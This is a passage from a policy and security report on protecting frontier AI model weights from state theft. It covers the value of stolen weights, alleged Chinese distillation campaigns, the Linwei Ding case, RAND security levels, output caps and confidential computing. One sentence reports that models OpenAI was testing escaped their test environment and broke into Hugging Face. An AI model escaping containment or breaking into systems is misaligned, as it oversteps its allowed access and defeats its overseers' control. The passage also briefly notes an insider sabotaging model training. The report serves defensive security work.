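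Leaked methods may help a rival with few chips even less than this arithmetic suggests, because some methods work better at large scale. Ho describes an experiment that compared a modern transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in a very small training run and 26 times more efficient in a run thirty times larger. If its advantage grew steadily between those points, a developer with a tenth of the compute would get about 2.6 times less benefit from switching to the transformer. The pattern may not hold for frontier training runs, which use far more compute than these experiments did. If it does, a rival with few chips would get much less than the leader from exactly the same methods. Stolen weights avoid this problem because the leader has already done the training at full scale.

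Stolen weights can also stay useful after a newer generation of models arrives, because a thief can use the stolen model to generate training data for the next one. This is a form of distillation, and having the weights lets the thief do it without paying for access or being noticed and cut off by the developer. Ho gives an early example of distillation, DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using 3% of the teacher's training compute. A frontier model is far larger and more capable than that teacher, so the saving may be quite different. Still, weights are more valuable than people usually assume when they say that a recipe serves many generations and weights serve only one.

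A shortage of chips would mainly limit how widely a state could use stolen weights. Two million H100-equivalents would be more than enough for its intelligence and military work, but not enough to supply the model to its whole economy while also training successors.

### What a rival can download for free

A state has little reason to risk stealing a closed model if an open-weight one is nearly as good. Open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the study took the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Because this method allows for uncertainty in the scores,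 an open model can count as having caught up while still scoring slightly lower. The gap grew to six months when the open model had to score higher.

Kimi K3 came out after that period. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the supposed American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. Hacking tests published a week later were evidence against that, at least for the abilities that would interest an intelligence agency most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that in October 2026 the best open model in cyber tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

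The gap in cyber ability between open-weight and frontier models seems to be shrinking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten. Public tests may understate the gap, however. *How far behind are open models* finds that it is almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. The private results may exaggerate the gap slightly, because the outside services that host open models sometimes run them badly. A reasonable overall estimate is four to eight months, with the higher figures more likely for the abilities that matter to states.

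A thief would therefore gain about six months over a state that downloaded the best free model. That is much less than the 15 months in the first illustration, and it weakens the argument considerably. A country with no AI industry also can never be very far behind, as long as some company close to the frontier keeps publishing its weights.

However, all these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Edwards and Emberson warn that their figure probably understates the true gap whenever a company holds back a better model. A single new model can also advance the frontier considerably. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, two months after the company's previous leading model. It scored about eight points higher than that model on a capabilities index, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Edwards and Emberson's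 average gap between open and closed models was also eight points, though the two scales may not match exactly. A thief who took such a model before its release might therefore have doubled the benefit of the theft.

Theft would also deprive other countries of warning. UK AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A secret theft ends that period early for one attacker, perhaps without the defenders knowing.

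### Why a few months might decide a great deal

If both sides improve at a steady rate, a six-month lead is useful but seldom decisive. It matters much more if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) refers to economic models in which automated research produces many years of progress in months.

A lead of a given length matters more when progress is faster. If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, a developer that is three months ahead has about 2.7 times as much effective compute as its rival. If the pace of progress doubles, effective compute grows 2,500-fold a year (50 × 50), and the same three-month lead gives the developer about seven times as much as its rival.

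METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence that such a speed-up has begun. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment, for which a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. The case for an acceleration is fairly strong, but its size is uncertain, and outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence.

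In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Growth in Anthropic's training compute has not sped up, so better methods must account for the whole increase. Ho's figures have compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving tenfold. If compute growth stayed the same, methods would have to improve 500-fold a year for the overall pace to double. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.7 times as fast as before, within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

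Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that the rate of discovery depends on the square root of their product. To make discoveries 2.7 times as fast with the same compute, researchers would need to do about seven times as much work. Since good ideas also become harder to find, Cotra guesses that the true figure is closer to ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

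The same formula gives a rough idea of what a rival could do if it stole such a model. Suppose the rival's researchers are as good as the leader's and the stolen model makes them ten times as productive, but they have only a tenth of the leader's compute for experiments. The two factors cancel, so the rival makes discoveries at the rate the leader did before it had AI assistance. The theft would help the rival greatly, but not enough to keep pace with the leader, and the rival would also need chips to run the AI assistants.

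A rival that neither stole the model nor got similar help from its own models would fall further behind. If the leader doubled its pace while the rival's stayed the same, a seven-month lag would grow within a year to 19 months of progress at the rival's pace. A state that foresaw this would have a strong motive to act early, by theft or sabotage.

Researchers still disagree about whether the acceleration will feed on itself. In the usual models of automated research, Ho explains, each improvement speeds up the next if additional research effort yields enough additional software progress. Below that threshold, the effect fades. Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back even millions of virtual researchers. METR,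 by contrast, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica.

### When the argument is strong enough to guide policy

The argument is persuasive when a thief would gain much more than a temporary half-year advantage because at least one of four conditions holds: there is a large gap in compute, even a short lead decides a lot, unreleased models are far ahead of public ones, or the thief steals repeatedly.

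The best-documented gap is in compute. It already exists between the United States and China, and it may widen. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of NVIDIA's by 2028 if the company cannot buy foreign memory chips. A state that cannot train a frontier model at all could get one only through theft or an open-weight release. Two leading American companies have no comparable gap between them, so stolen methods might well be worth more to either than stolen weights.

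Unreleased models are sometimes far ahead of released ones and sometimes barely ahead, so a theft may be most valuable in the days just before a major release. Whether a thief can steal repeatedly depends mainly on whether the developer notices the first theft. The claim that short leads will prove decisive is the least certain of the four, but it would have by far the largest consequences if true. This is perhaps somewhat less likely than not over the next two or three years. Preparing for it is still reasonable, because the strongest protections take years to build and a government that waited for proof would start too late.

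Governments that restrict chip exports have a further reason to protect the weights. Suppose new controls widen the compute gap in the fifteenfold illustration from tenfold to thirtyfold. A rival that already knew the methods would then need 15 months instead of 10 to match the leader on its own, and stealing the weights would save it that time. Controls that slow a rival's own development therefore increase its reward for theft, and a single theft can undo the controls' effect for a whole generation of models.

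## What is known to have been stolen so far?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a closed frontier model's weights. People have taken other things from AI developers, including chip designs and details of internal discussions, and the US government accuses Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models on a huge scale. What the takers gained varied widely, though news reports often call all of it AI theft.

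### Model weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. More than a hundred experts from over thirty countries and international organisations contributed to the report. No confirmed case seems to have come to light in the year since.

Weights have leaked, however. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, so neither case shows that anyone can break into a developer's own storage.

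Gaining access to a model is also different from stealing it. In 2026, unauthorised people apparently gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was releasing only under tight control because of its hacking ability (Hart, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*). An intruder who can send requests to a model can misuse it only until the developer cuts off access, while someone with a copy of the model file can keep using it indefinitely.

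### The distillation campaigns

The largest alleged losses involve distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. OpenAI made similar accusations. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, took up the complaint, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

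The most detailed accusation came on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 the six had extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges with American models. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The table draws on that article, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

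| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose and timing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, legal work and use of software tools, since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 | Training Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, since mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and multi-step tasks for its Qwen models, late 2025 |
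| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and other training data for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and multi-step tasks for its Step 4 model, late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Step-by-step reasoning, by mid-2026 |

Much of the evidence SecureWorld describes is about how accounts behaved. Groups of accounts shared similar registration and payment details, and some sent thousands or millions of queries on a single topic. Much of the traffic came through resellers that concealed the real customer. MiniMax reportedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Ordinary customers would be unlikely to produce all these patterns together, so the allegation of large-scale distillation is credible. Outsiders cannot easily check who controlled a given account, or how much its output contributed to a finished model.

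Release dates weaken part of the case against DeepSeek. The agencies say that distillation fed the training of its V3 and R1 models, and that V3's reported $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the American models it allegedly distilled, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out later, so their outputs can only have gone into updated versions. Some of the GPT-4 variants on the list are old enough that DeepSeek could have used them to train the originals.

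The agencies say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this is an inference, and that the agencies offer no direct evidence that Beijing directed or coordinated the campaigns. CyberScoop says Chinese leaders tacitly encourage the alleged practice. On the published evidence, the campaigns are the work of companies seeking a commercial advantage, and their government has probably chosen not to stop them.

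The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's commerce ministry said in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the allegations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said that American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power and threatened countermeasures. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

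The commerce ministry had already answered American accusations about Kimi K3 in much the same way. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated that earlier statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, and noted in its introduction that the ministry denied any distillation of American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, but the second would matter most if the first were false.

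The ministry is right that distillation is common. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics routinely distil commercial models in their research. The American complaint is about scale, disguise and breach of contract, since the developers' terms forbid this use. Chinese developers that publish their weights have mostly invited others to build on them, so an American company that distils a Chinese open-weight model isn't doing what the American developers complain of. The charge of double standards is stronger on copyright. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations for training on their work without permission.

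### Why distillation copies less than theft of the weights

Someone who distills a model learns only how it answered the questions it received. They still need a capable model to start from and the chips to train it.

Distilled text cannot replace a model's main training because there is too little of it. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens. A main training run might use 15 trillion, almost a thousand times as many. Distilled text is useful in later rounds of training, when a developer teaches a model particular skills, which fits the advisory's emphasis on coding, reasoning and tool use. At that stage, a token from a good worked solution can be far more useful than a token of ordinary web text, so the volume understates the benefit to the developer.

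A distiller also sees less of each answer than the model's owner does. Developers often hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers, partly because a rival could train on it. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of using prompts designed to get around this restriction. Someone who held the weights could read all the reasoning. They could also see the probability the model assigned to every possible next token. A student model learns more from these probabilities than from the chosen token alone.

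A developer also keeps some control over distillation, because it can close accounts and limit how fast customers send requests. The agencies suggest secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers, though The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would pay for poor answers and have no way of knowing. None of these measures works against a stolen copy running on someone else's machines.

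The performance of Chinese models is consistent with these limits, although it does not prove that distillation explains it. DeepSeek's own technical report puts its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, according to Lawfare. Kimi K3 also fell well short of the best American models on the hardest hacking tasks, where a thief with the weights would have matched them. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, overstated the point when he said that because Chinese developers distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". Imitation alone gives a developer little means of overtaking its source, but a developer can distil to save money and spend the savings on its own research.

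### The Linwei Ding case

American prosecutors have proved in court that Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, stole secrets about the company's AI supercomputers rather than its models. Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

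The documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The Justice Department's description does not mention model weights. A developer could use such information to get more performance from its hardware, which would be especially valuable if it could not buy enough advanced chips. It would still have to manufacture or obtain the chips.

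In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of that proof, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The prosecution had relied partly on Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage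 by US judge* (2026).

The seven theft convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

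In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government could therefore punish the companies without proving they had acted for Beijing.

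The case mainly shows how little skill an insider needs. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Ding copied files for almost a year, and he was still at Google in December 2023, nineteen months after he began. By the time Google detected and reported the theft, the documents had left its network. A trained agent with the same access could presumably have taken more and left fewer traces.

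### Break-ins, false identities and sabotage

In early 2023, hackers broke into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. They stole details about the design of its products from those discussions, but are not believed to have reached training data or algorithms, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, and the break-in became widely known only when the *New York Times* reported it the following year.

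The International AI Safety Report also mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service had read the email of some senior executives. That is much better evidence of a state operation than anything in the Ding case, though Microsoft is an intelligence target for many reasons besides AI. AI models can also be intruders. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

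Gekker and colleagues describe would-be insiders who apply for remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures, and who sometimes use sites known as laptop farms to gain access to company systems. The researchers doubt that ordinary background checks can stop capable groups aligned with foreign states.

Documented attacks on Chinese developers are rare. In one, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by altering code. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites the incident, which Reuters reported based on a Chinese news source, as a sign that even junior staff can do serious damage. No foreign government appears to have been involved, but the case illustrates how an insider can attack a model's integrity without stealing anything.

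The short list of known Chinese victims is weak evidence that other states do not target Chinese developers. Spies have less reason to steal weights that a company publishes, but they might still want the company's methods, unreleased models and plans. American intelligence agencies would not announce a successful operation against a Chinese developer, and a developer that discovered one might tell only the Chinese government.

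### How much the silence about weights proves

The public record overrepresents clumsy methods because they are easier to detect. Distillation leaves millions of requests in the victim's logs, and Ding stored Google's documents in an account that Google hosted. A good intelligence operation leaves no obvious sign that it copied a file, and the owner still has the original.

An owner that does notice a theft may keep quiet, because admitting it could alarm customers and investors, invite lawsuits or reveal a weakness before engineers have fixed it. General warnings to investors don't show whether a theft has happened. For example, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, quotes a filing in which a company lists model weights among the assets attackers might compromise and warns that its defences "will not provide absolute security". An intelligence agency that learns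 of a theft may also stay silent to protect its sources.

Other interests encourage exaggeration. American developers compete with cheaper Chinese models and could benefit from restrictions on them. The three agencies published their advisory shortly before planned talks between President Trump and Xi Jinping, and SecureWorld sees it as part of a broader government campaign against distillation. After the verdict in the Ding case, an FBI official said Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government", but the judge later found that prosecutors had not proved this. China's government also has an obvious interest in denying that Chinese companies depend on American work.

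The absence of a confirmed weight theft should do little to change anyone's estimate of whether one has happened. Suppose someone starts with an illustrative 40% estimate that a state has secretly copied a frontier model, and thinks such a theft would have had a 20% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.60), or about 35%. If the chance of publicity were 80%, the estimate should fall to about 12%. The 20% is probably closer to the truth than the 80%, because OpenAI's much less damaging break-in stayed out of the news for about a year even though the company knew of it.

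The models that Chinese companies release have stayed months behind the frontier, which is moderate evidence against a theft for commercial use. If a company sold access to a stolen frontier model or published it, its product would suddenly match the original even on the hardest tests, and outsiders would probably notice. The lag is almost no evidence against theft by an intelligence agency, which could run a stolen model on its own computers and keep the results secret.

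## What measures would keep a capable state out?

A developer's defences have to make copying an AI system very slow or make the copy useless, because the developer cannot count on noticing a theft and catching the thief afterwards. They also have to work against a state that may have recruited an employee, interfered with a supplier or found software flaws that nobody else knows about.

### How RAND chose its measures

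RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, according to its methods chapter, or 31, according to its conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and six worked on information security for national security agencies. The report lists 38 attack vectors. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

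The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector in a single operation, assuming the victim was an average technology company with SL1 security. RAND generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3, but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals and disgruntled employees could reasonably ignore those eight, but a state could then use them.

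The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The higher levels are therefore informed proposals, and nobody has shown that they would defeat a top-priority operation.

### What changes from SL2 to SL5

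The main changes concern where the weights are, how much data can leave and how many defences an attacker has to defeat.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | Company servers that meet the security rules | A few centrally managed locations | Physically separate machines or data centres with a few controlled connections | A completely isolated network, except for models in production use |
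| Outgoing data | Logs of all sensitive access | Limits on some connections, for example 1% of the file's size a year for researchers running their own code | Hardware limits on all connections, for example 5% of the file's size a year in total | At most 50 gigabytes a month by any route, including drives and paper |
| Independent layers of defence | No set number | Two | Four | Eight |

At SL2, a company encrypts the stored weights, requires a physical security key at login and hires outsiders to test its defences. These measures do little against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at this level.

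SL3 assumes the attacker may already be inside. Authorised staff can use the model but cannot read its weights directly. For example, a researcher might send the model text through a program that returns only the answer. RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people copy the weights, with several people approving each copy. Changes to sensitive code also need two people's approval, so an attacker who steals one login or bribes one employee gains much less. The company trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

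At SL4, engineers enforce the most important rules with simple hardware rather than software, because a state may know of flaws in the software. For example, a device at the boundary might pass requests and answers but be unable to run any other program. Security logs can leave through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so an intruder cannot go back through it to erase them. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours to give colleagues time to object. RAND recommends a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have direct experience of capable state attackers.

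SL5 adds near-total isolation, much stricter limits on suppliers, and mathematical checks of key hardware. It also protects against side channels, which are unintended clues such as radio emissions or the time a computation takes.

Each independent layer is supposed to hold even if all the others fail. If a state had a 50% chance of defeating each layer, independently of the others, it would get through a two-layer system 25% of the time, a four-layer system 6% of the time and an eight-layer system 0.4% of the time. Real layers often share staff and suppliers, so adding layers helps less than in this example. RAND therefore recommends testing each layer separately and treating the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

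The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a model could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND expects software that restricts what people can do with the weights to ease this conflict, since a researcher who can only ask the model questions is a much smaller risk than one who can copy them.

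### A cap on outgoing data

Because model files are so large, a developer can protect them by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. A 1-terabyte file takes about 12 days to transfer at 1 megabyte a second, and about three years at 10 kilobytes a second. At the slower speed, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take almost five years.

A cap on the rate at which data can leave the network slows the theft of a model. If copying the model out takes twelve days, the security team has some time to notice. A model that takes three years to copy will have lost most of its value by the end, because newer models overtake old ones quickly. A cap enforced in hardware, for example with cables of limited capacity, works even when nobody detects the intruder.

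RAND advises developers to leave a wide margin by assuming that the file is at most a tenth of its actual size. With a tenfold margin, a cap of 10 kilobytes a second would delay the theft of a 1-terabyte model by about four months. RAND's example for SL4 limits outgoing data to 5% of the file's size a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second for a model of that size. Stealing the whole file would then take 20 years, or two years with the tenfold margin.

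Internal research can work within a fairly tight cap on outgoing data because text is compact. At about four bytes per token, 10 kilobytes a second allows 2,500 tokens a second, or more than 200 million a day. A company's staff could read only a small fraction of that, but AI agents doing research could exceed it. A thousand agents that each wrote 50 tokens a second would produce 200 kilobytes a second, so most of that text would have to stay inside the protected area, and only the results could come out.

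Public services need to send out far more data than internal research models do. If a million customers each received ten tokens a second, the answers would add up to about 40 megabytes a second. At that rate, an attacker could send out a 1-terabyte file in seven hours. Splitting the service among many sites, each with its own cap, would lower the limit at each one, but a popular product would still need much looser limits than an internal research model.

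RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about caps. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind, since a cap that suits a research model could severely impair a public one. RAND warns that caps may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

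### The SL5 Standard

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make it an option for frontier developers by 2028 or 2029. Its engineers and strategists work with about a hundred technical participants from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The group released its first draft, version 0.1, in March 2026 as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

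The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the existing controls, specifies details they leave open and adds guidance. For example, the catalogue calls for two people to authorise certain actions but lets each organisation choose which ones. The overlay directs developers to emphasise actions that involve their most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. Organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what they would have to add. This first version covers only measures that take a long time to prepare.

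Other researchers are examining whether existing rules suit AI data centres. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats the sites used to train frontier models as a distinct kind of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft for public comment, analyses threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security.

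Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to fully automating AI research. They expect its best model to be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers, so the company would give up less by isolating it. Their design has several layers, from the building inwards.

The requirements for the building draw on American rules for rooms that hold classified information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and wireless devices are banned. Metal shielding blocks the faint radio signals that electronics give off, which can reveal what a machine is processing. Racks that hold the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the racks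 need that much.

The computers in the network have no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network can link several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, but all of them must meet the same standard. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that if one has a hidden flaw, the other still protects the data.

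Small enclaves within the network hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. Only tested and digitally signed code can run there, and hardware limits how much data can leave. The draft doesn't specify the exact limit, because the limit depends on the model's size and the expected attacker. Experiments designed by an AI model run outside the enclave, on a confined machine with few privileges. Keeping most software away from the weights leaves fewer flaws for an attacker to exploit.

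The company assigns every staff position to one of five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company also interviews those in the two highest levels and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

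The draft's staffing rules are stricter than they first appear, because every place from which someone can use the network must be inside a protected area. Taken literally, the rules require each researcher who uses the network either to hold the highest level, which is meant for custodians of the weights, or to work under constant escort. A later version will probably have to relax this requirement or reserve the network for a small group.

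Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private screening is good enough, because a company cannot consult the records available to a government. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor employees, and it is unclear how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard. It is also unclear whether certification means much when the company's own security chief grants it.

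### Encrypting the weights while the model runs

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in a cable, but the chips normally have to decrypt them to run the model. At that moment, someone who controlled the computer could read them from its memory. Confidential computing addresses this weakness with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that even the computer's administrators cannot look into. A typical system works as follows:

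1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This proof of identity and software is known as attestation.
3. A separate server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the server releases the key that decrypts the weights.
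5. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected environment, runs the model and lets out only the answer.

NVIDIA says its confidential containers release keys only after a successful check. An intruder who takes over the computer outside the container finds encrypted memory, and an altered program receives no key because its fingerprint is wrong. RAND recommends a stricter arrangement in which the protected environment creates the key itself and never releases it.

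Confidential computing can also hide customers' questions from the company that runs the model. Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic treat protecting the data and protecting the model as two aspects of the same system. Pattern Labs explains that with confidential computing, the parties to a cloud service do not need to trust each other with their secrets.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, although the version for AI chips was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Confidential computing has since spread. VentureBeat reported that 18% of organisations in a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research company IDC used it in production, and another 57% were testing it. The survey covered organisations in general, so it is weak evidence of how frontier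 developers protect their weights.

Important gaps remain in chip security. Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still relied on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. They want the AI chip to do both itself, so that it stays secure even if the main processor does not. Chip makers also did not promise to resist physical attacks, which a spy with access to a data centre might attempt. NVIDIA's newer Rubin systems extend encryption across a whole rack of chips, according to VentureBeat, which helps protect data as it moves between them.

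*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1 written after November 2025, reports that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing. Anthropic uses TPUs as well as chips from Amazon and NVIDIA. A developer with such a mix may have to keep its most sensitive model off the chips that lack confidential computing, or accept weaker protection when running it on them.

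A secure weight module would enclose the model in tamper-resistant hardware that can run it but never release the weights. Banks and certificate authorities already use similar devices, called hardware security modules, for cryptographic keys. These devices perform operations with a key without revealing it, and some erase the key if someone tries to open the case. A key takes up very little space, but a weight module would have to protect a terabyte or more of weights, along with many fast chips that use a lot of power and need cooling.

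RAND recommended developing such modules in 2024, and they still need research and engineering. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among possible AI security projects and the modules eighth. Neither was among the six projects the experts considered most cost-effective. Confidential computing is the better investment for the next few years, since developers can already buy chips that support it and press manufacturers to close the gaps.

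### Data centres that only run finished models

A data centre is easier to secure if it never trains or modifies a model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 sites that only do inference, or running a trained model to produce answers. These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others. Data diodes let information cross certain boundaries in only one direction. Engineers also use formal methods to prove mathematically that a component follows its specification, and they keep components simple to make these proofs feasible. A proof can cover every case the specification allows, whereas ordinary testing checks a limited number. However, a proof does not correct errors in the specification itself,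 and it may not cover manufacturing faults.

RAND concludes that companies or governments could build such sites today with proven technology. This is more optimistic than its 2024 judgement of SL5, but the task is much narrower. Researchers constantly change their code and examine their models in new ways, while the operators of a site that runs a fixed model can forbid both. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The complete system is still unproven, and RAND calls for detailed design and prototypes as the next step.

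These sites would not solve the problem of serving ordinary customers. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) listed whether inference could continue at all under SL5 as an open problem. RAND's design suggests that it can for a limited group of users who accept the restrictions. A developer that wants to sell its best model to millions of people will probably have to settle for less protection, or keep that model for internal use and sell a weaker one.

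### Keeping the model unaltered

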